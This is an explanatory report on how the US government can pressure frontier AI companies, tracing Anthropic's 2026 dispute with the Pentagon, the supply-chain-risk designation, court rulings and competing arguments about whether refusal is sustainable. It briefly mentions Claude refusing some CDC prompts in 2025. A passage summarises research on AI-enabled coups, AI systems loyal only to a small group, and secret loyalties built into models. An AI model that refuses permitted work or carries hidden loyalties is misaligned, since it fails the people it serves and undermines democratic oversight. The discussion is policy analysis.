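# Federal Leverage over Frontier AI Companies and the Cost of Refusing the Government

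## What a president can give or take away, and the dispute that tested it

Federal leverage over a company consists of the benefits the US executive branch can withhold from it and the burdens it can impose. Frontier AI companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, develop the most capable general-purpose AI models and are subject to this leverage in several ways. Federal agencies buy their models. The Commerce Department decides where the advanced chips that run those models may be exported. Their data centers need electricity, permits and sometimes federal land, and the Justice Department or the Federal Trade Commission can challenge their mergers. Presidents seldom make these decisions themselves, but they appoint most of the officials who do.

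A refusal is a company's decision not to allow a use, accept a contract term or supply a capability that the government demands. A refusal is partial if the company sells the government nearly everything it asks for but withholds, for example, a single use. A refusal is sustained if it outlasts the first penalties.

In early 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, came into open conflict with the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which since September 2025 also calls itself the Department of War) after refusing part of a contract demand. The Pentagon wanted an all-lawful-uses term, which lets the government use a model for anything the law permits, whatever the company's own usage policy. Anthropic insisted on two exceptions. Within a week of its public refusal, President Donald Trump had ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Secretary of Defense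 Pete Hegseth had formally declared the company a risk to national security.

### Not buying, penalizing, compelling

A government that dislikes a supplier's terms can stop buying, penalize the supplier, or force it to supply. Each action has different legal limits, but the Anthropic dispute mixed all three.

The government may stop buying from a company, as any dissatisfied customer may. Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California noted in her March 2026 *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* that no one in the case, including Anthropic, disputed the Pentagon's right to stop using Claude and find a vendor with looser terms. A company dropped this way loses the sale but keeps its other customers.

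A penalty uses powers that no ordinary customer has. Lin gave two examples of how the measures against Anthropic reached beyond the Pentagon's own purchasing. The National Endowment for the Arts could not have used Claude to design its website, and a company whose customer-service chatbot ran on Claude could not have worked as a defense contractor. The chatbot example is a secondary boycott, an order that other companies stop dealing with the target, even in business unrelated to the government. In the same court's later *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued on August 27, Lin distinguished "contractual power" from "sovereign power". The government uses contractual power when it ends a contract or declines to award one. She reasoned that making a public example of a company falls outside that power because it works by deterring third parties, here other AI companies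 and defense contractors.

The government can compel a company to supply it, mainly through the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president require companies to accept and prioritize orders needed for national defense. A company under a valid order would still be paid but could not refuse, whereas lost sales and penalties only make refusing expensive.

It is hard for outsiders to tell whether the government is penalizing a company or just choosing not to buy from it. The Pentagon has wide discretion over which contractors it hires, so, as Lin pointed out, it could enforce a boycott by quietly declining to sign new contracts with firms that kept working with Anthropic. A contractor that lost business this way might never learn why.

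### The levers

The table sets out the main powers, with the usual route to a decision and to a court.

| Lever | Legal basis | Who decides | How fast it bites | Which court can review it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts | Federal Acquisition Regulation; termination clauses | The buying agency | Hours to weeks | Court of Federal Claims for money; district court for constitutional claims |
| Supply-chain-risk designation | Section 3252 (10 U.S.C. § 3252); Section 4713 (41 U.S.C. § 4713) | Secretary of Defense; under Section 4713, any agency head | Can be immediate | Section 3252: district court. Section 4713: D.C. Circuit only |
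| Export licenses | Export Control Reform Act of 2018 | Commerce, consulting Defense, State and Energy | Weeks to months; new rules can bind at once | Very limited; the Act excludes most ordinary review |
| Energy, federal land and permits | Federal Power Act, Clean Air Act, public-land laws | Interior, Energy, environmental and power regulators | Months to years | District court or court of appeals, depending on the statute |
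| Antitrust and merger review | Sherman, Clayton and Hart-Scott-Rodino Acts | Justice Department or Federal Trade Commission | Usually a 30-day first wait for mergers; lawsuits take far longer | District court, where the agency must sue to block a deal |

The administration used contracts and designations against Anthropic. It is not known to have used export licenses, energy and permits, or antitrust in the dispute.

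A supply-chain-risk designation is a formal finding that buying from a company endangers national security systems, which lets the government exclude the company as a supplier and subcontractor. Two laws allow such a designation. Congress wrote the narrower one, Section 3252, after concerns in 2010 that a globalized computer industry left military systems open to attack. The broader one, Section 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. A company excluded under the 2018 act has 60 days from the notice to petition the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*). Anthropic had to litigate on both coasts because challenges under the two laws go to different courts.

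The government can also shut out a contractor through ordinary suspension and debarment, an older and slower process. In most cases, it has to give the company notice and hear its objections before imposing a long-term ban. The law firm Venable's *Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Declaration Raises Federal Contractor Concerns*, written just after the announcements of February 27, noted that the administration did not appear to be taking this route.

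### From first use to ultimatum

Lin recounted the dispute in the district court's August order and described the facts as undisputed except where she noted otherwise. US intelligence and defense agencies had used Claude since 2024, at first through the data-analysis company Palantir. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a line of models for national security customers. After 18 months of vetting, a Pentagon security agency gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance. In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, and in August the General Services Administration, which buys for the whole government, agreed to offer Claude Gov to all three branches.

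All this happened under Anthropic's usage policy. By January 2026 the version for the Pentagon permitted foreign-intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, which was more than Anthropic allowed its commercial customers. It had always prohibited the mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, but Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing those prohibitions and could not directly see what the Pentagon did with the model.

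The dispute began in the fall of 2025, when the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform for AI tools. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and accept the all-lawful-uses term, for itself and its contractors and subcontractors. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two.

On January 9, 2026, Hegseth turned the demand into general policy. In the Department of War's AI strategy memorandum (2026), he instructed that "any lawful use" language go into every Pentagon contract for AI services. The instruction appeared in a subsection titled "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". Officials had 180 days to arrange this, according to Carahsoft's summary for vendors, *Guidance Department of War AI Strategy*, which would have run into July. Anthropic's deadline fell 49 days after the memorandum.

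Meanwhile, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, negotiated by email from early December to March 4, exchanging arguments and draft contract language. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave, and that in surveillance work it might collect more about Americans than its user intended. He also argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing laws were not written to address, a problem that better engineering would not solve. He offered more than once to help the Pentagon move to another vendor if it decided Anthropic was the wrong choice.

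The two men also disagreed about what Anthropic was asking for. Michael later declared that at a meeting on December 4 the company's leaders had said the Pentagon would need to call them in real time for permission to cross one of the red lines. He called this a demand for an "approval role" in operations. The district court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operational decisions beyond the usage policy. Still, contractual red lines do pose the difficulty Michael complained about. If exceptions are possible, somebody has to grant them, and a military will not readily let a vendor do it.

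By then the argument was public. Amodei had published a long essay in January that called for "bright red lines" against AI abuses within democracies, and he discussed the subject with The New York Times in an interview on February 12. Newspapers cited unnamed people describing the talks and each side's position, and quoted Hegseth's remark that the Pentagon would not employ models "that won't allow you to fight wars". Michael and Amodei complained to each other about the "noise".

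Hegseth met Amodei and Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, on February 24. By Heck's account, which the government does not dispute, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable. But he said the Pentagon had many other vendors that had never raised those concerns and would never hold a veto over it. He did not describe the models as unsafe or compromised. He gave Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on Friday, February 27 to accept all lawful uses. Otherwise, he said, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and every other agency. Or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

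### The refusal and the two posts

Anthropic answered in public on February 26. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that the company could not "in good conscience" agree. He supported lawful foreign intelligence work and partially autonomous weapons, and accepted that fully autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defense once they were reliable and properly overseen. He wrote that Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on making them reliable, but the Pentagon had not accepted. On surveillance, he pointed out that the government can already buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that AI can assemble these scattered records into a picture of a person's whole life, at massive scale. A term allowing all lawful uses would therefore permit the kind of surveillance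 he most objected to.

Amodei also said that Hegseth's two threats contradicted each other, since Hegseth was treating Anthropic as a security risk in one and Claude as essential to security in the other. He conceded that the Pentagon had the right to choose its contractors, and promised a smooth handover if it chose someone else.

At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, Trump posted on Truth Social that a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" would not dictate how the military fights. He accused Anthropic of trying to "STRONG-ARM" the Pentagon into obeying its terms of service instead of the Constitution, and of putting American lives at risk. He instructed every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. He also promised that the government would never do business with the company again. If Anthropic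 was not helpful during the phase-out, Trump wrote, he would use the full power of the presidency to make it comply, with "major civil and criminal consequences to follow".

Hegseth posted on X a little over an hour later. He accused Anthropic of "a master class in arrogance and betrayal" and of seeking a veto over the military's operational decisions, and he repeated that the Pentagon must have unrestricted access for every lawful purpose. He said he was directing the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and that any company doing business with the military had to immediately end "any commercial activity with Anthropic". He called the decision final and said Anthropic would keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months, until a "more patriotic" replacement was in place.

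Neither man cited a statute, as the district court noted in March. Their posts combined acts that the law treats separately. Ending the Pentagon's own use of Claude was a buyer's decision, while the permanent ban across every agency and the secondary boycott were penalties. The demand for six more months of service, backed by a threat of prosecution, came close to compulsion, though Anthropic had already offered to help with the transition and so had no reason to resist. The boycott had the weakest legal basis. Venable compared it to the "Huawei ban", which stops federal contractors from using certain Chinese telecommunications equipment even in their private business, and pointed out that Congress had expressly authorized that ban. The government later conceded in court that no statute supported Hegseth's boycott.

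Agencies began acting on the president's post within hours. That Friday evening, the General Services Administration removed Anthropic from USAi, its AI platform for agencies, and from its main purchasing program. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude. State Department staff received instructions "to cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP", including its work as a subcontractor. On Saturday, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission turned down a request to use Claude. The Treasury announced on Monday that it was ending its use of Anthropic's products, and the Department of Veterans Affairs suspended access on Tuesday. Many of these offices were not involved in the dispute over weapons and surveillance.

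### The designation letters

The formal paperwork came after the announcement. On March 2, Michael finished a four-page memorandum on the risk that Anthropic posed, which was the only analysis behind the designation. Hegseth signed the determination on March 3. On March 4, Anthropic received two letters from him, both dated March 3, one under Section 3252 and one under Section 4713. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) in the D.C. Circuit concerns the Section 4713 notice.

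The Section 3252 letter took effect immediately and had no end date. It gave Anthropic thirty days to appeal but did not include the factual basis for the finding. Its scope was much narrower than that of Hegseth's post. It barred Anthropic from supplying national security systems, as contractor or subcontractor, but did not restrict the private dealings of companies that also worked for the military. Amodei (2026) cited this narrower scope the next day in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, telling customers that the designation covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts. But Hegseth had not withdrawn the post, so cautious contractors had to decide which of his two statements to believe.

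On the morning the letters arrived, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft of the contract. He wrote that he had gone over it with the Pentagon's lawyers and added, "I think we are very close here."

### What the government disputes

The government accepts this sequence of events but disputes the motive. Anthropic claimed First Amendment retaliation, meaning that the government penalized it for protected speech. The government replied that it acted because it had lost trust in Anthropic, and that it would have assessed the same risk even if Anthropic had made no public statements.

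Michael's memorandum gives the fullest account of how that trust supposedly failed. He wrote that the risk rose when Anthropic insisted on terms stricter than the law, and again when it sought a role in approving operations. It rose further when the company grew "increasingly hostile" in the press during private talks, and when one of its executives questioned the use of Claude in an active military operation. The government's lawyers added an episode from 2025 in which Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. This is weak evidence, because the agency was using the ordinary commercial model and Anthropic worked with it on a fix. The executive's questioning appears more serious, but Michael named no step the executive took to stop the operation, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

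Judges have disagreed about the government's motive. The district court concluded in August that the measures punished Anthropic for its public criticism. Lin relied on the memorandum's complaints about the press and on the fact that no one had mentioned a supply-chain risk until the talks became public. In an April order, a D.C. Circuit panel attributed the determination to the refusal itself (reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy, *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation*, 2026). The D.C. Circuit upheld the Section 4713 exclusion on September 25 (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026) by a 2–1 vote (Morse, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). Anthropic asked the full court for a rehearing on October 13, and the case was still open in November (Civil Rights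 Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*).

The motive for the penalties matters to any other company considering a refusal. If criticism in the press brought them on, a company might refuse quietly and lose only the contract, but silence would not help if the refusal alone was enough. The ultimatum of February 24 gives the government's position some support, because Hegseth tied the designation to the contract term and did not ask for a retraction or silence. But it also undercuts the security rationale, because Hegseth offered to drop the designation in return for a signature, which would not have stopped a company that meant to sabotage its own models.

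## Three views: refusal is unaffordable, refusal can be sustained, or nothing is being punished

Whatever Hegseth's motive was, other companies now have to judge how much a refusal like Anthropic's would hurt them. Some observers think the government can do so much damage, so quickly, that no company could keep refusing for long. Others point out that Anthropic has kept refusing and still has customers. The administration and its allies deny that the government is punishing anyone. In their view, it has only declined to depend on a supplier it does not trust.

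Much of the argument comes from briefs that outside groups filed to help one side win Anthropic's D.C. Circuit case. Anthropic's supporters had good reason to stress the damage, because courts rarely suspend a government action unless the action threatens harm that a later judgment can't repair.

### Refusal is unaffordable

A company that refuses one department may face action from others. Hegseth's designation under Section 4713 covered only the Pentagon, but Anthropic explained in its April brief how the exclusion could spread. The same 2018 act set up the Federal Acquisition Security Council, an interagency body that includes the Pentagon, and a finding by one member can start a process that ends with the company's exclusion from the whole government. The executive branch can also interrupt a company's business in other ways. In June it ordered Anthropic to suspend two models, and developers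 in India lost access to them overnight (Constantin 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). That order may have been unrelated to the contract dispute, but a company already fighting the Pentagon remains exposed to such actions by the rest of the government.

The next step in the argument is that customers leave before a court rules. TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026), which three other technology associations joined, explains why a contractor might drop Claude even if the contractor had never sold Claude to the Pentagon. Software companies use Claude to write and test code throughout their products, and they often cannot tell afterwards which lines Claude wrote. The exclusion covers anything a contractor uses to perform a Pentagon contract, so each contractor had to find out whether Claude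 had been used in any of that work.

On March 6 the Pentagon's chief information officer gave contractors 180 days to confirm in writing that they had complied, and allowed exemptions only in "rare and extraordinary circumstances". TechNet reported that contracting officers were asking for compliance within days or weeks, while some of its members expected to need at least six months to replace Claude. Because of Hegseth's post about "any commercial activity", a cloud company that offered Claude alongside dozens of other models could not tell whether it had to withdraw Claude from customers with no government business. TechNet described terminated contracts and frozen partnerships but gave no company names or dollar amounts. The Taxpayers Protection Alliance Foundation (2026), a free-market group, argued in a brief that the posts had made Anthropic a "pariah" to its commercial partners.

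Litigation takes longer than the Pentagon's 180 days. Anthropic petitioned the D.C. Circuit on March 9. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reports that on April 8 the court declined to suspend the designation, although it thought Anthropic would probably "suffer some irreparable harm" in the meantime. The judges promised to move quickly, and they ruled on September 25, 200 days after the petition. The Pentagon's 180 days had run out on September 2. Even if Anthropic had won, many contractors would already have paid to replace Claude, with little reason to pay again to bring it back.

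Delay matters more in AI than in most industries. A frontier AI company has to pay for each new model out of revenue and investment, and if its models fall behind, its customers can move to a rival within weeks. The Taxpayers Protection Alliance Foundation argued that the government had denied Anthropic the scale it needed to compete, at a critical point in the technology's development. This is plausible but hard to test, because a company's progress depends on much besides federal business. There is also little sign that investors pulled out. Chambers (2026), a legal directory, reported that a group of "values-led investors" had filed a brief on Anthropic's side, though such investors are probably the least likely to leave over a dispute about principle.

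Meanwhile, rivals take the work. According to Constantin, the Pentagon's chief technology officer reported by September that about 90% of the Pentagon's classified AI workload had moved off Anthropic's models. If the replacements come with an all-lawful-uses term, the company that refused has lost the business without preventing the use it objected to, and its board might fairly ask what the refusal achieved.

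The last premise is that other companies will see all this and comply in advance. Anthropic made that argument in October, when it asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's claim that the September ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* summarizes the petition as a warning that US companies now risk punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. CCIA, one of the associations behind the TechNet brief, similarly argues in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that more kinds of conduct can now count as a supply-chain risk and that contractors face more uncertainty.

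Some signs of caution have already appeared. Fortune (2026) reported that more than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, warned in a brief that the blacklist could damage the whole American AI industry. They signed as individuals. Neither OpenAI nor Google was on the list of supporters in Anthropic's April brief, although companies often prefer to speak through their trade associations. TechNet predicted instead that technology companies would reconsider whether selling to the government was worth the risk. If they stopped selling to it, the government would have less leverage over them because it could no longer threaten to cancel their contracts.

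Hwang and Roland (2026), in *Amicus Brief in Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*, presented the more limited position of a group led by the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology policy think tank. The group included the Institute for Progress and the writers Dean Ball and Dwarkesh Patel. It objected to the government's process, but urged the court to preserve the Pentagon's lawful powers and did not argue that companies cannot afford to refuse. Congress required notice, a chance to respond, and a finding that no less intrusive measure would do, because it did not want to create a "free-floating power to disable otherwise qualified sources". The notice period, normally 30 days, also matters commercially because it is the only time a company can answer an accusation before its customers have to act on it. Hegseth invoked the statute's exception for urgent cases, so Anthropic never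 had that time.

People who worry about the abuse of advanced AI have a further reason to care whether companies can refuse. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, considers how a small group could seize power even in an established democracy. Leaders who want to seize power today need many people to cooperate, but they could do without that cooperation if AI systems loyal only to them could replace soldiers and officials. Forethought counts heads of state among the people most likely to attempt such a coup. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) makes the related argument that automating police forces, intelligence services and armies weakens the check provided by their members' ability to refuse certain orders.

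Both works bear on the Pentagon's contract with Anthropic, though neither is about it. If machines take over work that people could once refuse to do, the companies that supply the machines are among the few left who can refuse. If the government can ruin any company that refuses, that check disappears too. Davidson and colleagues recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers, so that no single developer can build secret loyalties into all of them. But having more providers also makes each one easier to replace, so the government loses less by punishing one that refuses.

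### Refusal can be sustained

Anthropic refused the government in February and was still in court over it in November. The argument that other companies could do the same rests more on how judges and customers behaved in those nine months than on theory.

The argument that refusal can be sustained starts with how little federal agencies were paying Anthropic for some of what they used. The General Services Administration, or GSA (2025), set the price of its government-wide offer at $1, and the Pentagon's agreement had a ceiling of $200 million. A company that earns most of its revenue from businesses and consumers can lose contracts like these and stay in business. However, the $1 price does not include what defense contractors spend on Claude, and the designation also applies to their Pentagon work.

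The courts also blocked the most damaging measures fairly quickly. Lin issued a preliminary injunction 27 days after the two posts, stopping the government-wide ban and the secondary boycott while the case continued, and in August she ruled against both. The D.C. Circuit left the Section 4713 exclusion in place. But by the Pentagon's own account, quoted in Anthropic's brief, that exclusion bars contractors from using Claude only "while working on Department contracts". They may use it for other work. If customers understand that, the company loses only its military business.

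Even the exclusion may not last. In the legal publication Lawfare, Morse counted three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit reversed rulings that had sided with the executive branch, and he expects the full court to rehear Anthropic's challenge. Bot Mutiny reported that Anthropic's petition cited fifteen outside briefs supporting it, including ones from trade associations, former national security officials and 149 former judges. But a rehearing could take months more and Anthropic could still lose, so Morse's forecast is most useful to a company that can afford to wait.

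The government also seems to want Anthropic's models. According to Anthropic, Pentagon officials had called Claude "far and away the best" AI model before the dispute. In April TechNet cited an Axios report that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, was using Anthropic's newer Mythos model despite the blacklist. TechNet also cited a CNBC report in which Trump said Anthropic was "shaping up" and a deal with the Pentagon was possible. Less than two months earlier he had promised never to do business with the company again. In August the US District Court for the Northern District of California noted that the government was talking with Anthropic about using Mythos in several sensitive settings.

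An official who needs a company's product has a reason to settle with the company, but also a reason to force it to supply the product, as Hegseth had threatened to do under the Defense Production Act. The government may therefore be slower to cut off a company whose model is better than its rivals' and quicker to try to compel it.

Anthropic can also sell to state and local governments. On June 29, 2026, while the Section 4713 exclusion was in force, California made Claude the first AI productivity tool available to all its state agencies. State agencies, cities and counties can buy Claude at half price per user, with free staff training and technical help from Anthropic's developers (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom announces a first-of-its-kind partnership*, 2026). Agencies order through a new state portal that lists AI tools and their prices.

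California's Department of Motor Vehicles was already using Claude to cut waiting times, and the state agency that runs the country's largest Medicaid program was using it for internal work. The state's technology department and its emergency services office were using Anthropic's tools to find and fix security flaws in state software. The Pentagon had just declared Anthropic's products a security risk to its own systems, but California evidently did not share that concern about its own.

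In March, Governor Gavin Newsom had signed an order on AI purchasing that lets California separate its approval of vendors from the federal government's "if needed". Axios' *AI+ Government* described the order as a clear criticism of the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic. The Washington Examiner's *Newsom bets California government on Trump-scrutinized Anthropic AI* likewise contrasted the June agreement with the administration's restrictions on the company. Newsom, a Democrat who often fights with Trump, has political reasons to buy from a company Trump has attacked, and other states may not share them.

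California's agreement with Anthropic is good evidence that a federal designation does not automatically deter other governments, but much weaker evidence that those governments can replace lost federal revenue. The governor's office put no dollar value on the agreement, and no agency has to buy anything. The California Department of Technology's *California expands AI access across state government through Anthropic partnership* (2026) presents it as a discount that departments can use. In August the Governor of California (2026) listed it among the state's latest efficiencies, next to changes in hiring and in health and safety.

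The argument may also fit Anthropic better than it would fit a smaller company. In the ownership disclosure filed with its brief, Anthropic named two public companies with stakes of 10% or more, Google and Amazon's cloud business. Owners that large can help a company through a bad year. But both also sell cloud services to the Pentagon, so Hegseth's boycott, had it survived, would have forced them to choose between their military customers and their investment. Anthropic's ability to hold out therefore depended partly on a court protecting its backers too.

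### The government is choosing a supplier

The administration's defenders start from the question of who should make military decisions. Hegseth's remark about vendor vetoes and Michael's complaint about an "approval role" both concern this question. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank founded by former Trump officials, developed the argument in the only outside brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit. O'Neill (2026), in *AFPI files amicus brief supporting government authority in Anthropic case*, objected to a "private permission structure" for national defense. Voters can remove a president who misuses the military, but they cannot remove the chief executive of an AI company.

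Amodei accepts part of this, writing in his February statement that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. The disagreement is over whether a usage restriction is a military decision. Anthropic presented its limits as facts about a product. In a January email to Michael, which the US District Court for the Northern District of California quoted, Amodei wrote that the proposals came from knowledge of how "these particular models behave", not from doubts about the Pentagon's expertise. That is a good defense of the restriction on autonomous weapons, since a manufacturer usually knows best when its product will fail. It works less well for surveillance, where Amodei's main objection was that the law permits too much. AFPI can reasonably answer that Congress should decide what the law permits.

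Research on AI-enabled coups partly supports AFPI here. Forethought lists the leaders of frontier AI projects alongside heads of state as the people most likely to attempt one. Someone who fears concentrated power has little reason to feel safer because an unelected executive has the final say. But the two dangers are not equal, because a supplier that can only withhold its product has much less power than a government that can use the product and punish the supplier.

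AFPI's next premise is that a supplier that sets conditions is a risk even if it means no harm. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) argued that Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vendor keeps control over lawful military uses. Suppose an intelligence unit has built its work around Claude and then has to ask whether a new task counts as mass surveillance under Anthropic's definition. The unit may hesitate, or find mid-operation that the company reads the contract differently. It cannot fully rely on its tools, even though nobody has sabotaged them.

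The Pentagon's lawyers made a more technical version of this point. Michael's memorandum had suggested that Anthropic could interfere with Claude after the Pentagon installed it, which turned out to be wrong. By Anthropic's account, which Bot Mutiny reported, the Pentagon then argued that its real concern was the changes Anthropic could make before releasing each new version. AI companies release new versions often, so the Pentagon has to trust the developer again each time. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the D.C. Circuit majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that keeping Claude in its systems was a security risk.

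But every AI developer can alter the next version of its model. The government conceded before Lin that Claude was no riskier than any other model whose inner workings are hard to inspect. Anthropic stood out because officials had stopped trusting it. AFPI's supporters would answer that a buyer is entitled to judge whether a supplier can be trusted, and that a general who doubts one does not have to prove the doubt correct before choosing another.

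Even Anthropic accepts that the government may stop buying from it. The Taxpayers Protection Alliance Foundation agreed that the government does not violate the First Amendment merely by declining to contract with a company that cannot meet its terms. Defenders of the exclusion can extend this reasoning to subcontractors, because a buyer who has rejected a component does not want it to return inside someone else's product. If so, even a very costly exclusion from Pentagon work is a purchasing decision, and Anthropic lost the business because it turned down the customer's terms.

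Thayer said that a company may criticize the government and decline its business. The objection was to "reserving a private veto over lawful operations" while benefiting from being built into military systems. So AFPI accepts a company's refusal to do any military work but objects to partial refusals like Anthropic's, where the company wants to remain a supplier and rule out one or two uses. This position is coherent, but it would force a developer that supports most military work and opposes one use to abandon either its objection or the customer.

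The argument is weakest on the choice of method. Anthropic listed the ordinary tools available to the Pentagon, which could have ended the contract for convenience, negotiated with its main contractors to remove Claude, found Anthropic not "responsible" enough for new awards or, in extreme cases, begun debarment. Hegseth instead chose a statute that, as far as Anthropic knew, no agency had ever publicly used. The only known action under any part of the 2018 act was against a Swiss company with Kremlin ties. A defender could reply that ordinary tools work contract by contract, which is slow when a model has spread through many suppliers' products. That may be true, but Congress considered speed when it wrote the exception for urgent cases, and Hegseth wrote only one sentence about the urgency of this case.

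AFPI's premise that elected officials should decide also supports limits on Hegseth, because the members of Congress who set conditions on the designation power have as good a claim to decide as the president. The Foundation for American Innovation (2026) made this point for its group, writing that Congress had entitled every American company to a fair process before exclusion. Thayer conceded that national security "cannot become a phrase that ends judicial review".

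The right to choose a supplier also cannot justify the secondary boycott that Trump and Hegseth announced, or their ban on Claude at agencies with no military role. O'Neill and Thayer defended the Pentagon's control over its own systems and did not address those measures. That makes their position much stronger, but it covers only part of what the government did.

The administration has since moved toward a general rule. According to Constantin, a presidential memorandum in June barred vendors from disabling, degrading or modifying a model the military depends on without the government's prior approval. This rule treats all suppliers alike and directly addresses the fear that a vendor will change or withdraw a model. Anthropic's supporters can also argue that a rule like this might have met the Pentagon's security concern in February without a designation.

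### The factual questions

Much of this disagreement depends on facts, but some of it is about values, and evidence will not settle whether an elected official or an engineer should decide what an AI system may do in war.

- How much revenue can the government actually reach? If it can reach only its own contracts, most frontier AI companies could survive losing them. The answer changes if contractors drop a company's products from their private work as well, or if commercial customers leave because they fear they will be next. Lost revenue of this kind is hard to trace, since a customer seldom explains why it did not renew.

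- What will the courts allow, and how soon? Anthropic won an injunction against the broadest measures within a month, yet the narrower exclusion outlasted the Pentagon's own deadline for removing Claude. A company deciding whether to refuse needs to know which of those experiences is typical. It also needs to know whether a judgment in its favor brings customers back.

- Can the government withhold chips, power or merger approval from one company? That could do far more damage than a lost contract, because a developer without computing power cannot train or run its models. But officials usually exercise these powers through general rules and slow procedures, which may make it difficult to single out one company without leaving evidence of the reason. If they did single one out, it would also be hard to go on describing the government as a customer choosing a supplier.

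- Who needs whom? The Pentagon says it has other vendors and has moved most of its classified work to them. Parts of the government have nevertheless kept using Anthropic's models or asking about new ones. The balance could shift with each release, so a company might be able to refuse safely in one year and not in the next. It also depends on whether rival developers accept the terms that the first company turned down.

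- Do companies in fact hold out? Anthropic is one case, with unusually rich backers and a founding commitment to AI safety that made surrender costly in its own way. Law firms and other businesses have faced similar pressure from the same administration, and some gave in while others sued. A company can also give way without announcing it, by accepting a contract term it would once have rejected, and outsiders may then never learn that there was anything to refuse.

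## Government contracts and how much revenue they reach

The cost of refusing the government depends more on a company's customers than on its own federal contracts, which are small. Customers that also sell to the government may drop the company to protect their own contracts.

### How federal agencies buy AI

Anthropic's July 2025 agreement with the Pentagon was one of four, each worth up to $200 million. Google, OpenAI and xAI signed the others. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes the agreements using more than 400 pages of documents the outlet obtained through a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit. The companies agreed to build prototypes of AI tools for uses ranging from logistics and intelligence to "warfighting". They also promised to brief officials on their models, forecast the risks of their own products and take part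 in simulated crises. In return, the Pentagon could give them test data and briefings on its missions and the threats it faced, which would help them design products the military wanted to buy.

Anthropic announced its award as a "two-year prototype other transaction agreement". The Pentagon uses other transaction agreements to buy outside the ordinary federal purchasing rules, mostly for research and prototypes. They reduce bureaucracy, but one expert told the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) that they are also a perfect way to hand out sweetheart deals. They make it just as easy to exclude a company, since officials have fewer procedures to follow and a rejected company has fewer grounds for complaint.

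The $200 million was a ceiling, the most the Pentagon could spend under the agreement. The Pentagon commits money as it orders work, and may stop far below the limit. CBS News reported that Trump's order canceled "more than $200 million in federal contracts", but that figure seems to count the whole ceiling as if Anthropic would have received it. A prototype agreement can also lead to much more than its ceiling. If the prototype succeeds, the Pentagon can, under certain conditions, award its maker a larger production contract without a new competition. Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out over a follow-up deal to put Claude on classified networks, so Anthropic was risking later contracts as well as the remaining prototype money.

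Civilian agencies can buy through the General Services Administration, where Anthropic's $1 price brought in almost nothing. A company accepts such a price hoping that federal employees will come to depend on its product and their agencies will later pay full price. The company also has to qualify before it can sell to agencies. In June 2025, Claude received the highest federal security authorizations for handling unclassified data, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California.

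Much federal use of Claude involves no contract between Anthropic and an agency. The Pentagon reached Claude Gov through partners' platforms, and contractors sold the government software that had Claude built in or that they had written with its help. In these cases the agency pays a company such as Palantir or a cloud provider, which pays Anthropic, and Anthropic may record the money as a sale to a business. Government agency contracts bring in less than 1% of Anthropic's annual revenue, as reported in Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026). This is the most-quoted figure on the subject, and it comes from the prospectus Anthropic prepared for its initial public offering (IPO). If it counts only Anthropic's own contracts with agencies, the true share of revenue that comes directly or indirectly from federal spending is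 higher.

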